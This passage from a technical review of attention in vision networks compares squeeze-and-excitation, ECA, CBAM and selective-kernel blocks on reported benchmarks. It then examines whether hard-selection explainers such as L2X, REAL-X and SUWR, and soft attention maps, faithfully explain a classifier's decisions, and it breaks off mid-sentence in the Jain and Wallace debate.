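A block for $C$ filters with reduction ratio $r$ has $2C^2/r$ learned parameters. With $r = 16$, this is 8,192 for 256 filters and 524,288 for 2,048 filters. ResNet-50 has room for 16 blocks, which together add about 2.5 million parameters to the network's 25.6 million. More than 60 percent of the added parameters are in the last three blocks, where the layers have the most filters. Hu and colleagues found that leaving out those three blocks raised the top-5 error (the share of images whose correct label is not among the network's five best guesses) by less than 0.1 percentage points.

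The number of arithmetic operations rises by only 0.26 percent because the two small layers process one list of averages rather than a whole grid of positions. On an ordinary processor, labelling one image took 167 milliseconds instead of 164.

### Differences from dasNet

dasNet's selector can respond to the network's first guess. An SE block receives only the averages from its own layer, and nothing computed later in the network can change its weights.

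Multiplying by a sigmoid is a smooth operation, so backpropagation can train the SE blocks and the filters together from the start, and the filters can adapt to the reweighting during training. Stollenga and colleagues instead evolved their selector for an already trained network and kept its filters fixed.

dasNet's softmax makes the filters compete, since the weights have to average 1. Hu and colleagues chose the sigmoid because they wanted the block to be able to emphasise several filters at once. Each score goes through its own sigmoid, so raising filter A's score from −3 to 3 leaves filter B's weight at 0.95. The filters can still influence one another through the hidden units, which combine their averages. A sigmoid also never exceeds 1, so an SE block can only weaken a filter or leave it nearly unchanged, whereas dasNet can strengthen one.

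Guo and colleagues credit SENet with the first channel attention, although dasNet came three years earlier. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) claim more narrowly in *ECA-Net* that SENet was the first effective way to learn channel attention, and the results give this some support. On CIFAR-10, SE blocks cut the error of a 110-layer ResNet from 6.37 to 5.21 percent, a relative reduction of 18 percent, compared with about 4 percent for dasNet. On CIFAR-100 the relative reductions were 11 and 2 percent. The comparison is loose because the underlying networks differ and Hu and colleagues trained the filters along with the blocks. But SE blocks also scaled to ImageNet, where a group of SE networks won the 2017 competition with a top-5 error of 2.251 percent, compared with 2.991 percent for the previous year's winner.

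### Where the gain comes from

Hu and colleagues tested the parts of the block by changing them one at a time in ResNet-50 and training each version on ImageNet. The table gives the top-1 error, the share of images for which the network's top guess is wrong.

| Version of ResNet-50 | Top-1 error | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No SE blocks | 23.30% | 25.6 million |
| SE blocks | 22.28% | 28.1 million |
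| No averaging over positions | 22.93% | 28.1 million |
| Largest response instead of the average | 22.57% | 28.1 million |
| Tanh instead of the sigmoid | 23.00% | 28.1 million |
| ReLU instead of the sigmoid | 23.47% | 28.1 million |
| Reduction ratio of 2 | 22.29% | 45.7 million |
| Reduction ratio of 32 | 22.72% | 26.9 million |

The blocks lower the error by 1.02 points, and the extra parameters alone don't explain this. The version without averaging has as many parameters but lowers the error by only 0.37 points. Lowering the reduction ratio from 16 to 2 adds another 17.6 million parameters without reducing the error further.

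In the version without averaging, the two small layers run separately at each position and receive only the responses at that position. The fall in accuracy suggests that about two thirds of the gain depends on information from the whole image. A filter covers a small patch, and the average gives its layer a summary of the rest of the image. However, this version also gives each position its own weights, so the test changes two things at once. A cleaner test would average over the image but let the weights vary by position, or use a single patch to set the weights for the whole map.

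With ReLU, which replaces negative scores with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the network did worse than it did with no blocks, so multiplying filters by computed numbers isn't enough to help. Hu and colleagues conclude only that the excitation step needs careful construction. One likely reason for the worse result is that a ReLU weight can be exactly zero. The filter then contributes nothing on that image, and backpropagation sends no correction to the filter through that map or to the score that produced the zero. A ReLU weight also has no upper limit, so it can enlarge a response as well as remove it. Tanh keeps the weights between −1 and 1, but a negative weight reverses the sign of every response in the map.

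The ordinary ResNet-50 also provides a test of fixed filter weights, which the dasNet experiments lacked. It uses batch normalization, which brings each feature map to a standard range and then multiplies it by a learned number that is the same for every image. Li, Sun and Wu (2019), in *Attentive Normalization*, write out the combined formula, in which the SE weight multiplies both this learned number and the constant that batch normalization adds afterwards. Batch normalization alone could therefore reproduce the effect of any SE weight that stayed the same for every image. The gain from adding SE blocks must come from weights that change with the image, or from some effect of the blocks on training.

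Hu and colleagues also added blocks to one stage of the network at a time. Adding them to the first or second stage lowered the error by about 0.3 points, and adding them to the third lowered it by 0.62. The third stage's six blocks gave more than half of the full gain with about 0.8 million parameters.

ResNet-50 adds the output of each group of convolutions to a copy of the group's input, carried by a skip connection. The standard SE block acts on the convolutions' output before this addition, so even a weight of zero leaves the copy untouched. Moving the block within a layer group made little difference, except that placing it after the addition raised the error to 22.78 percent. Repeated weakening of the copy does not seem to explain this increase, although repeated weakening had harmed the deepest Residual Attention Network when its masks multiplied everything. A block on the skip connection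 alone also weakens the copy each time, yet its error was 22.20 percent, slightly lower than the standard design's.

The blocks can also go just after the 3 by 3 convolution inside each group, where there are a quarter as many filters. Since the number of parameters in a block grows with the square of the number of filters, these blocks need about a sixteenth as many. The error was 22.48 percent, so they kept four fifths of the gain.

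### ECA: comparing a filter with its neighbours

Later designs mostly change either the summary of each feature map or how that summary becomes a weight. GSoP-Net, for example, replaces the averages with a table of how strongly each pair of filters varies together, which increases the computation for the whole of ResNet-50 by about 60 percent. Wang and colleagues instead asked how much of the SE block they could remove.

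ECA-Net argues that the narrow hidden layer in squeeze-and-excitation networks breaks the direct link between a filter's average and its weight. To test this, it keeps the averages and the sigmoid but tries simpler ways of computing the score.

| How a filter's score is computed | Learned numbers per block | Top-1 error |
|---|---|---|
| Its own average, unchanged | 0 | 24.00% |
| Its own average times a learned number | $C$ | 22.93% |
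| All the averages, each with its own learned number | $C^2$ | 22.58% |
| Three neighbouring averages, with the same three numbers for every filter | 3 | 22.57% |

The last row is Efficient Channel Attention (ECA), which slides a small one-dimensional kernel along the list of averages. If the kernel's learned numbers are 0.2, 1 and −0.5, and the neighbouring averages are 1, 2 and 0.5, the middle filter's score is 0.2 + 2 − 0.25 = 1.95, and its weight is 0.88. In the final design, the number of neighbours grows slowly with the number of filters. The ECA blocks in ResNet-50 have 80 learned numbers in total, compared with 2.5 million for SE.

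These results cast doubt on how much it matters to capture dependencies among filters, which is what Hu and colleagues designed the SE block to do. Making each filter's weight depend only on that filter's own average gives most of the improvement. Adding information about all the other filters lowers the error by only another 0.35 points, and information about two neighbouring filters works just as well.

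It's odd that neighbouring filters help at all, since the order of filters in a layer is arbitrary. Before training, filter 17 has no more in common with filter 18 than with filter 400. Training could place related filters next to each other because an ECA block makes that useful, but Wang and colleagues don't show that this happens.

The evidence in ECA-Net that ECA beats SE is weaker than it looks. ECA-Net reports an error of 22.52 percent for ResNet-50 with ECA, compared with 23.29 percent with SE and 24.80 percent for the plain network. But the SE and plain results were copied from Hu and colleagues, who used larger batches and a different learning rate. On MobileNetV2, a small network for phones, every version was trained with the same settings, and the error was 27.44 percent with ECA and 27.58 percent with SE, a difference of only 0.14 points.

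### CBAM: filters first, then positions

The Convolutional Block Attention Module, or CBAM (Woo, Park and colleagues, 2018), weights filters and then positions. It summarises each feature map by its average response and its largest response. The largest response can distinguish a map with one strong response from a map with many weak ones and the same average. CBAM passes both summaries through the same two small layers, adds the resulting scores, and applies a sigmoid to get the filter weights.

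The second step works on the reweighted maps. At each position, the module takes the average and the largest response across all the filters, which gives two grids. A single 7 by 7 convolution turns these into one grid of scores, and a sigmoid turns the scores into a spatial map that multiplies every feature map alike:

$$y_{c,i,j} = m_{i,j}\,a_c\,x_{c,i,j}$$

For 256 filters on a 14 by 14 grid, a mask in the Residual Attention Network has 50,176 values, one for each filter at each position. CBAM computes only 452, one for each of the 256 filters and one for each of the 196 positions, so it can't set each filter's weight at each position independently. If it weakens one corner, it weakens that corner by the same proportion for every filter.

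| Version of ResNet-50 | Top-1 error |
|---|---|
| No attention | 24.56% |
| Filter weights from averages (SE) | 23.14% |
| Filter weights from largest responses | 23.20% |
| Filter weights from both | 22.80% |
| Both, then a spatial map (CBAM) | 22.66% |
| A spatial map, then both | 22.78% |
| Both and a spatial map in parallel | 22.95% |

Adding the spatial map to CBAM's improved filter weights lowers the error by 0.14 points in the best order and by 0.02 when the map comes first, but raises it by 0.15 when the two run in parallel. Most of CBAM's lead over SE in this test comes from using the largest responses to compute the filter weights, and the spatial map contributes little. Woo and colleagues say that every arrangement of the two parts beats filter weights alone, and conclude that using both kinds of attention is crucial, but this is true only in comparison with SE.

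CBAM's lead over SE also depends on the network. Its error was 0.84 points lower on ResNet-101 and 0.96 points lower on MobileNet, but on ResNeXt-50 the two were nearly equal, at 21.92 and 21.91 percent.

### Selective Kernel networks: a choice of filter size

In *Selective Kernel Networks*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) use computed weights to change how large an area each response covers. An ordinary layer has filters of a fixed size. Their unit instead runs several branches side by side, each with a different filter size, and mixes the results in proportions that depend on the image.

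Suppose one branch has 3 by 3 filters and another has 5 by 5. The unit adds the branches' outputs, averages the sum over all positions, and uses these averages to compute a pair of scores for each output map, one score per branch. If the scores for a map are 1 for the small filter and 0 for the large one, a softmax gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the map consists mostly of the small filter's responses. The scores depend on the image and might be reversed for a different one.

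As in dasNet, raising one weight lowers others, but only among versions of the same output map, so favouring the small filter in one map does not lower the weights in other maps. Guo and colleagues put the method in its own category, branch attention. Li and colleagues report that units in the trained network could capture objects of different sizes, and take this to confirm that the units adjust the area they cover to the input. This is soft attention because the unit computes every branch before mixing them, so choosing a size saves no computation.

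### Learning what to suppress

*Learning to ignore* (Laakom, Chumachenko and colleagues, 2021) argues that irrelevant features are easier to learn than relevant ones, because backgrounds and image borders look similar across many categories, whereas each category has its own distinguishing details. The block therefore scores how irrelevant each filter is and gives filters with high scores low weights.

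Three ways of flipping the weights were tested. The first multiplies the sigmoid by a constant $\alpha$ and subtracts the result from 1. The second takes the sigmoid of 1 divided by the original weight. The third reverses the sign of the score before applying the sigmoid. On ImageNet, the best version had an error of 22.59 percent, compared with 22.70 percent for an ordinary SE block. The gap was much wider on CIFAR-100, where the errors were 30.95 and 32.80 percent.

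The theory behind these results has a problem, because "irrelevance" is only the score with its sign reversed, and reversing the sign doesn't create a new kind of block. The score is a sum of hidden values multiplied by learned numbers, so an ordinary SE block can produce the same weights by reversing the signs of those numbers. The learned numbers normally start at random values that are as likely to be negative as positive, so neither version starts with an advantage.

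Laakom and colleagues reply that flipping changes the corrections that backpropagation sends to earlier layers, so training reaches a different solution. This holds if both blocks have the same learned numbers. But if one block's output numbers have the opposite signs, the two blocks compute the same weights and send back the same corrections.

With $\alpha = 1$, the first and third versions are the same function, since $1-\sigma(x) = \sigma(-x)$, so their errors should be similar. On ImageNet they were, at 22.60 and 22.59 percent. On CIFAR-100 they were 32.50 and 30.95 percent, although each is an average of three runs whose spread was at most about a quarter of a point. Either three runs are too few to show how much the results vary, or the versions differed in some way that the paper doesn't mention. Either way, the improvement of 1.85 points over SE can't count as evidence for learning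 to ignore.

Setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 keeps the weights between 0.5 and 1, so no filter can lose more than half its strength. This helped on CIFAR-100, where the error was 31.40 percent, but on ImageNet the error was 23.03 percent, higher than with ordinary SE blocks.

### How the blocks compare

Several groups have trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet both with and without SE blocks, which makes it possible to compare the gain across training methods.

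| Training | No attention | SE | CBAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, 100 passes over the data | 24.80% | 23.29% | not tested |
| Hu and colleagues, longer training | 23.30% | 22.28% | not tested |
| Woo and colleagues | 24.56% | 23.14% | 22.66% |
| Laakom and colleagues | 23.73% | 22.70% | 22.91% |

SE blocks lowered the error by 1.0 to 1.5 points in every comparison, but the training method matters as much as the blocks. With longer training and a few other changes, the plain network reached 23.30 percent, the same as the SE network in the first row. The variants' advantage over SE is less consistent. CBAM did better than SE in one group's experiments and worse in another's. The 22.52 percent that Wang and colleagues reported for ECA is only 0.18 points below the SE result of Laakom and colleagues, who used the same batch size and initial learning rate.

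In the most recent comparison, *Lightweight Channel Attention for Efficient CNNs*, Kanaparthi and Padamata (2026) trained two smaller networks, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, on CIFAR-10 with SE, ECA and their own Lite Channel Attention (LCA), which is meant to restrict ECA's comparisons to groups of filters. They also measured the time to process one image on an A100 graphics card.

| Block | Accuracy, ResNet-18 | Time | Accuracy, MobileNetV2 | Time |
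|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.97% | 2.18 ms | 92.63% | 5.33 ms |
| SE | 95.20% | 3.50 ms | 92.80% | 7.26 ms |
| ECA | 94.68% | 3.10 ms | 93.10% | 6.49 ms |
| LCA | 94.68% | 3.18 ms | 93.10% | 8.84 ms |

On ResNet-18, ECA and LCA were less accurate than the plain network. Kanaparthi and Padamata call their accuracy competitive and suggest that light blocks suit light networks. The differences are too small to support either reading. The test set has 10,000 images, so SE's lead over the plain ResNet-18 is only 23 images. At 95 percent accuracy, the choice of test images alone gives a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, and each figure comes from a single training run.

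ECA and LCA have identical accuracies on both networks and the same reported number of added parameters, 36 on ResNet-18 and 59 on MobileNetV2. By the paper's formula, LCA should add far more parameters than ECA. With 512 filters and five neighbours, LCA would add 640 and ECA would add five. The LCA block used in the experiments may therefore have done the same computation as ECA, in which case the study compares two designs rather than three.

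SE blocks added 0.1 percent to ResNet-18's arithmetic but 60 percent to the time per image. ECA added only 36 parameters but increased the time by 42 percent. When a graphics card processes one small image at a time, each extra step adds a fixed delay, however little it computes. Hu and colleagues measured a slowdown of only about 10 percent when training ResNet-50 on batches of 256 images.

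## Whether selected glimpses or patches explain the decision

Hard attention seems to explain a decision by ruling out parts of the image, because a pixel the network never processed can't have influenced the label. With soft attention, every position contributes something, so none can be ruled out.

If we repaint everything outside the glimpses from a finished run of RAM and rerun the model with the same random draws, it produces the same label. The first location doesn't depend on the image, so the first glimpse contains the same pixels as before and leads to the same second location, and so on through to the label. Repainting the areas that a saliency map leaves dark may change the label, because the network has processed the whole image and may depend on those areas.

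### How much of the image stays unread

On 60 by 60 images, each of RAM's glimpses consists of patches 12, 24 and 48 pixels wide. When the widest patch lies inside the image, it covers 2,304 of the 3,600 pixels, or 64 percent. On 100 by 100 images, the widest patch is 96 pixels wide and can cover 92 percent. Four glimpses, each shifted slightly toward a different corner, can together cover an entire 60 by 60 image. RAM took up to eight glimpses, so it may read every pixel in a single run.

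Most of this coverage is blurred. The sharp patch covers 4 percent of a 60 by 60 image, so eight glimpses cover at most 32 percent at full resolution. Elsewhere, the exclusion argument rules out fine detail, such as the exact course of a thin stroke, but not brightness or large shapes. RAM also receives much of the clutter in blurred form, since a fragment 8 pixels wide still takes up about four numbers in the widest patch, although Mnih and colleagues suggest that attention models can ignore clutter "by not looking at it".

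The argument is stronger for models that take only small, sharp crops. In Harvey and colleagues' face experiments, five glimpses covered at most 3 percent of each photograph.

Even a small glimpse can contain several things. If a glimpse shows a duck's beak with water behind it, the label "duck" may depend on either. The selection limits the possible evidence but doesn't show which part the network used. To find out, one would have to paint over the beak and the water separately and measure how the output changes. Some glimpses may not affect the decision at all, because RAM's training gives every glimpse in a successful run the same reward.

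### A blank patch that gives away the answer

Suppose every image has an object in the middle and a blank strip on each side. A selector receives the whole image and recognises the object. If the object belongs to class A, the selector passes on the left strip, and if it belongs to class B, the right strip. The classifier can then label every image correctly by learning that "left" means A and "right" means B, without receiving any pixels of the object.

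The exclusion argument holds for this classifier but not for the whole network. Replacing the object in a class A image with one from class B leaves the left strip unchanged, but the selector now passes on the right strip and the label changes. Pixels the classifier never read therefore determined the label through the selector. Someone looking at the selection would wrongly conclude that the network recognises objects by their blank backgrounds.

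This leak is possible only if the selector has information that the classifier lacks. RAM's location network and classifier use the same summary, which contains only what RAM has already read, so the choice of location can repeat information from an earlier glimpse but can't add any about the unread part of the image. RAM could still recognise an object in its second glimpse and then send its last glimpse to a blank corner as a signal. The full sequence of glimpses would show this, but the last glimpse alone would be as misleading as the blank strip.

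In Saccader and the spatial transformer, the component that selects regions processes the whole image, so its choice of region can itself encode the predicted class. DRAM's choice of glimpses can do the same to a lesser extent, because the model has a coarse view of the image.

### One pixel per digit

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that trained selectors do learn such codes. They studied systems in which a selector keeps a few features of the input, such as pixels, and a classifier predicts the label from those features. Two well-known examples, L2X and INVASE, train both parts together to give the correct label a high probability. INVASE also penalizes each feature it keeps, whereas L2X fixes the number of features in advance.

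This reward doesn't require the kept features to be informative. The system replaces the other features with a filler value, so the classifier can detect from the pattern of filler which ones the selector kept. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a selector that keeps one pixel can encode up to 784 different messages in its position, and it needs only ten, one for each digit.

Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under such a penalty keeps at most one feature. The selector itself classifies the image, using a different pixel to stand for each class. Keeping more pixels would increase the penalty without improving the prediction. If the label is uncertain, the selector can use more pixels to encode probabilities. There are 306,936 ways to keep two pixels out of 784, and each could stand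 for a different set of class probabilities.

In one experiment, L2X reached 96.0 percent accuracy on MNIST while keeping only one pixel per image. The brightness of one pixel isn't enough to distinguish ten digits, so the pixel's position must have encoded the label.

Joint training can also hide features that affect the prediction. In a medical example from the paper, a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts whether a patient will die. The selector can use the troponin level to choose which image to pass to the classifier, which can then infer from the type of image whether troponin was abnormal. Troponin therefore affects every prediction but never appears in the explanation. The central symbol in Larochelle and Hinton's bar test had a similar role.

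### Classifiers trained on random subsets

To detect these codes, Jethani and colleagues train a separate classifier, EVAL-X, on random subsets of the features. For each training image, they keep or drop each feature by a coin toss that doesn't depend on the image, so the pattern of kept features carries no information about the label and EVAL-X has no code to learn. After training, EVAL-X labels images using only the features the selector chose. If its accuracy is much lower than the original classifier's, the original classifier was probably relying on the pattern of selected features.

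A selector can signal the class through its choice of patches, regardless of what they show. An ordinary deletion test doesn't check for this, and it gives the network masked images unlike those it was trained on. Training a new classifier on the selector's masked images removes the mismatch, but the new classifier can also learn to infer the class from which patches were kept.

Jethani and colleagues use the same idea to train the whole system in REAL-X, their alternative to L2X and INVASE. Its classifier learns only from random subsets of the features, and its selector learns to keep a small number of features from which this classifier can predict the correct label. Because the classifier never adapts to the selector's choices, the two can't learn to encode the prediction in the choice of features. As a control, Jethani and colleagues built BASE-X, a similar system that trains the selector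 and classifier jointly.

The table gives the results on MNIST. A classifier that received the whole image was 97.8 percent accurate. For each method, Jethani and colleagues chose the setting that kept the fewest pixels while staying within 5 percent of that accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy with its own classifier | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
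| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |

Given only the single pixels that L2X selected, EVAL-X was about as accurate as guessing. The comparison between REAL-X and BASE-X is the most informative because they differ mainly in whether they use joint training. For some images of a 1 or a 7, BASE-X selected few pixels or none, and an empty selection can itself encode the label.

Jethani and colleagues also created three tasks with eleven random numbers as features. The sign of the eleventh number determines which of the others affect the label. REAL-X selected the eleventh number every time, while the jointly trained methods selected it 24 to 62 percent of the time. REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features than INVASE did. On the first task, they made up 10.7 percent of REAL-X's selections and 1.3 percent of INVASE's.

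These tasks were small enough to check EVAL-X itself. Eleven features have 2,048 possible subsets, and Jethani and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each subset. EVAL-X's AUROC scores (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) were at most 0.027 below those of the separate classifiers, and REAL-X ranked first whether EVAL-X or the separate classifiers did the scoring.

The last test used 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of them showing an enlarged heart. A convolutional classifier was 78.0 percent accurate with the whole image. L2X reached 75.0 percent with its own selections, and BASE-X reached 74.3 percent with its own. When EVAL-X was used instead, their accuracy fell to 54.0 and 51.7 percent, and INVASE scored 52.3 percent, all close to chance. Jethani and colleagues report that REAL-X did better than all three.

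Two radiologists then ranked the four methods on 50 of the X-rays by whether the selected areas gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, compared with 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. This is strong evidence that REAL-X's selections are plausible, but not that they are faithful, because the radiologists had no way to tell what the classifier had used.

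EVAL-X may also underrate small selections. It is trained on images whose pixels are each kept or removed by a coin toss. This keeps about 392 of an MNIST image's 784 pixels and almost never fewer than 330, so a selection of one or fifty pixels is unlike anything EVAL-X was trained on. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) adds that replacing the removed pixels with a constant value makes it hard for a classifier to learn the right probabilities, and that a selection based on poor probabilities may be meaningless. REAL-X's own classifier is trained in the same way as EVAL-X, so the test may give REAL-X an advantage.

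### How a selector can mislead a fixed classifier

Training the classifier separately prevents it from developing a shared code with the selector, but REAL-X's selector still receives the whole image and can choose evidence that favours a particular answer. Suppose the left strip is blank in every A image and in two thirds of B images, while the right strip is blank in every B image and in two thirds of A images. If the classes are equally common, a blank left strip means A with a probability of 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. A classifier trained on random subsets would learn this probability correctly.

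A selector that recognises the class can now pass on the left strip for every A image and the right strip for every B image. The classifier then gets every label right, even though a blank strip chosen without looking at the image would indicate the right class only 60 percent of the time. EVAL-X's accuracy would also be perfect, because it too chooses the more probable label. Only its confidence, which would stay at 0.6, would reveal the trick. Passing on the object would give higher confidence, so REAL-X would learn this trick only if the penalty for selecting the object's pixels outweighed that gain.

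*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) defines leakage broadly enough to include this. A selector is free of leakage if the probability of each selection depends only on the content it passes on, not on the hidden features or the label.

They illustrate leakage with two numbers, each 0 or 1, and a label equal to their sum.

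| First number | Second number | Label | What the classifier receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | First number is 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Second number is 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Second number is 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

The classifier receives at most one number, but it can always determine both. When the first number is 1, the selector sends it only if the hidden second number is also 1, so the selector's choice reveals the second number.

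Oosterhuis and colleagues tested existing methods on a larger example of this kind, with ten binary features and a label that depended on all of them. Because there were only 1,024 possible inputs, they could calculate, for each number of features kept, the best accuracy any selector could reach without leakage. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and another method, TabNet, all exceeded this limit, so all four must leak. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two features.

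### Selection without leakage

Oosterhuis and colleagues' own method, sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR), starts with no features. At each step, the selector receives only the features it has already selected and either stops or adds more, but it can never remove one. No choice depends on a hidden feature, so they can prove that SUWR has no leakage.

The first choice has to be "blind", meaning it can't depend on the image. Suppose a selector can send the classifier only one of two strips, and it sends the left strip if that strip contains an object and the right strip otherwise. When the classifier receives the right strip, it can infer that the left one is empty without receiving it.

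RAM chose its glimpses in much the same way ten years earlier, so its full path is also free of leakage by this definition.

On MNIST and a similar set of small clothing images, SUWR was more accurate than REAL-X for the same number of pixels or patches. It classified one image of a bag correctly from four patches of 3 by 3 pixels, three along the edges and an empty one at the top. The empty patch can be real evidence because SUWR chose it before knowing it was empty, and a shirt might have filled it.

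On synthetic tasks with a switching feature, SUWR's AUROC was about 0.02 higher than the best competing method's. Oosterhuis and colleagues suggest that codes learned from training data often fail on new data, so leakage may reduce accuracy as well as mislead people. But SUWR has to rerun its selector at every step, and these images were only 28 by 28 pixels. Scaling the method to larger inputs remains future work.

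*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) keeps joint training but tries to disguise the selection. It mixes each feature with a random value drawn from that feature's values across the dataset. For a feature value of 10, a random draw of 5 and a mask of 0.8, the classifier receives 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. Because there is no fixed filler value, the classifier can't easily detect which features the selector kept.

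The system draws each random value separately, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so the draws could create visible speckle that reveals the mask. Ellinson and colleagues argue that the classifier would first have to learn how the features normally vary together, and they found no leakage in their experiments, even with strongly correlated features. The exclusion argument doesn't strictly apply to this system, because a feature with a mask of 0.1 still contributes a tenth of its value.

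Ellinson and colleagues list REAL-X as a method that avoids leakage, while Oosterhuis and colleagues found that it leaks. Ellinson and colleagues use "leakage" to mean that the classifier learns a code from the selections, which REAL-X prevents. Oosterhuis and colleagues also count selections that depend on hidden features, which REAL-X can still produce.

### Masking the photograph before a second network

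Some recent systems for photographs use one network to select regions and a second to classify them. In *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025) built such a system, iFAM, from two vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. The first network assigns each patch to the background or to a part of the object, and the second receives only the object patches. iFAM masks the background at the second network's input because deep features already draw on much of the image, so masking them wouldn't remove the background's influence.

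Aniraj and colleagues trained iFAM on photographs of 200 bird species and tested it on birds placed against misleading backgrounds. It was 86.1 percent accurate, while the first network alone, which masks deep features, was 76.0 percent accurate. A version without the extra training terms that shape the parts reached 80.2 percent.

The mask keeps outside pixels from the second network, but it can itself carry information from outside the selected region, contrary to what Aniraj and colleagues claim. The first network receives the whole image, and joint training adjusts it to help the second, as in L2X. Aniraj and colleagues acknowledge that jointly trained selectors can encode the class, and they rely on the part-shaping terms to discourage this. These terms favour smooth regions that represent the same parts across classes, which makes a one-patch code unlikely. But the size, position and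 outline of the mask can reveal the class, since a silhouette is often enough to identify a bird.

The results on misleading backgrounds show that iFAM relies less on the background, but not how much the second network learns from the mask's shape. One could measure this by filling the selected patches with plain grey and checking how often the second network still gives the correct label.

iFAM's separate parts also make it easier to find out which evidence counted. In one dataset, most of the cats in the training photographs were indoors and most of the dogs outdoors. One of iFAM's eight parts consistently picked up indoor furnishings. When Aniraj and colleagues removed this part before the second stage, accuracy on the hardest group of test images rose from 78.8 to 81.7 percent. The furnishings had therefore influenced some of the decisions.

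A follow-up by Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, also isolates the parts from one another, so that the features for a bird's head come only from the head patches. They tested the effect on photographs of faces by predicting attributes such as smiling from the matching part of the face and from other parts. When they masked the deep features of DINOv3, a large pretrained network, the matching part's average precision was only 0.036 higher than that of the other parts. When they masked the input instead, it was 0.266 higher. On bird photographs the differences were smaller, at 0.019 and 0.070, probably because the colours of a bird's head and wings are often related.

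A test on chest X-rays measured how often the most predictive part overlapped with the area that radiologists had marked as diseased. The preferred two-stage system scored 0.76, compared with 0.58 for a one-stage system. But another two-stage system with equally strict masks scored only 0.56, so isolating the parts can't by itself explain the gain. The preferred system uses hard masks to make predictions and soft masks to compute the training corrections, which tends to produce larger parts. Larger parts have an advantage on this test because any overlap counts as a success.

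The two-stage design roughly doubles the computation. Its first network processes the whole image, so the outline of each isolated part can still carry information from outside that part.

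## Whether a soft attention map explains the decision

A soft attention map gives every position some weight, so it only ranks them. People tend to read the brightest area as the reason for the label, which is correct only if the positions with the largest weights also contributed most to it.

### Weight and contribution

In the simplest design, the network computes a weighted sum of the features, $z = \sum_i \alpha_i a_i$, and the classifier scores each class $c$ by multiplying $z$ by a list of learned numbers $w_c$. The score then splits into one term per position:

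$$s_c = \langle w_c, z\rangle = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\langle w_c, a_i\rangle$$

The map shows only $\alpha_i$. The contribution of position $i$ to class $c$ is the product of $\alpha_i$ and $\langle w_c, a_i\rangle$, the evidence that the features at that position give for the class.

| Position | Weight | Evidence for "cat" | Contribution to "cat" | Evidence for "dog" | Contribution to "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
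| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.48 | | 0.42 |

The network answers "cat", and position 2 supplies 0.40 of that answer's score of 0.48. Without position 2, "dog" would win by 0.40 to 0.08. But the map gives position 1 four times as much weight as position 2, so someone looking at it would wrongly conclude that position 1 decided the answer.

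A bright area in the map may count against the label, but the map can't show this because softmax weights are never negative.

The missing factor, the evidence $\langle w_c, a_i\rangle$, is the derivative of $s_c$ with respect to $\alpha_i$, so multiplying each weight by its gradient gives the contribution. The result is exact only if everything after the weighted sum is linear. In a caption network, where a recurrent network processes the sum, the product is an approximation that holds for small changes in the weights.

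### Three further gaps

Even an exact contribution belongs to a position in a grid of features rather than a patch of the photograph. Each deep feature depends on a wide area of the image, so the evidence of 2.0 at position 2 may come partly from pixels under position 1. If so, painting over those pixels would change both rows of the table.

Features can also reach the classifier without being scaled by the map. The Residual Attention Network multiplies features by one plus the mask. If the first position above had a mask value of 1 and the second a value of 0, the first would contribute 0.2 to "cat" and the second 2.0, so the dark position would contribute ten times as much as the bright one.

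The third gap is that all classes share one map. In the table, "cat" gets most of its score from position 2 and "dog" gets nearly all of its score from position 1, but the weights are the same for both. The map therefore can't show why the network scored one class higher than the other. Caption networks compute a new map for each word, but all the candidates for that word still share it.

When a network has several attention maps, they don't show how much each one contributed to the decision. For a photograph of a climber in Jetley and colleagues' paper, the lowest of three maps highlights the surrounding rock, the middle one the harness and equipment, and the highest one the climber. The classifier can use the weighted sums from all three, so the label might depend mainly on the climber or mainly on the rock.

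### The dispute that began with text

The argument over whether attention weights explain decisions started with networks that read text. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks that weight the words of a passage before classifying it or answering a question about it. They compared the weights with two other measures of importance, the gradients and the effect of leaving out each word, and found mostly weak agreement. They then shuffled the weights among the words while keeping everything else fixed, and the output often hardly changed. They also searched, for each passage, for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but still gave nearly the same output, and often found them.

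Weak agreement between the attention weights and the gradients shows that they can't both rank importance correctly, but it doesn't show which is wrong. Shuffling tests whether the output for a particular passage depends on how the network distributed the weights. The search shows that other weights can lead to the same output, though the network might never produce them itself.

Shuffling the attention weights can also leave the output almost unchanged because the positions hold nearly the same information. If two positions have evidence values of 2.0 and 2.1, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of 2.01, and swapping the weights gives 2.09. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar et al., 2020) traces the problem in recurrent text networks partly to this kind of similarity. The same may happen in convolutional networks, where neighbouring positions draw on overlapping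 areas of the image.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had treated the weights as free numbers to adjust separately for every passage, whereas a real network computes them with learned parameters that it shares across all passages. They proposed four tests:

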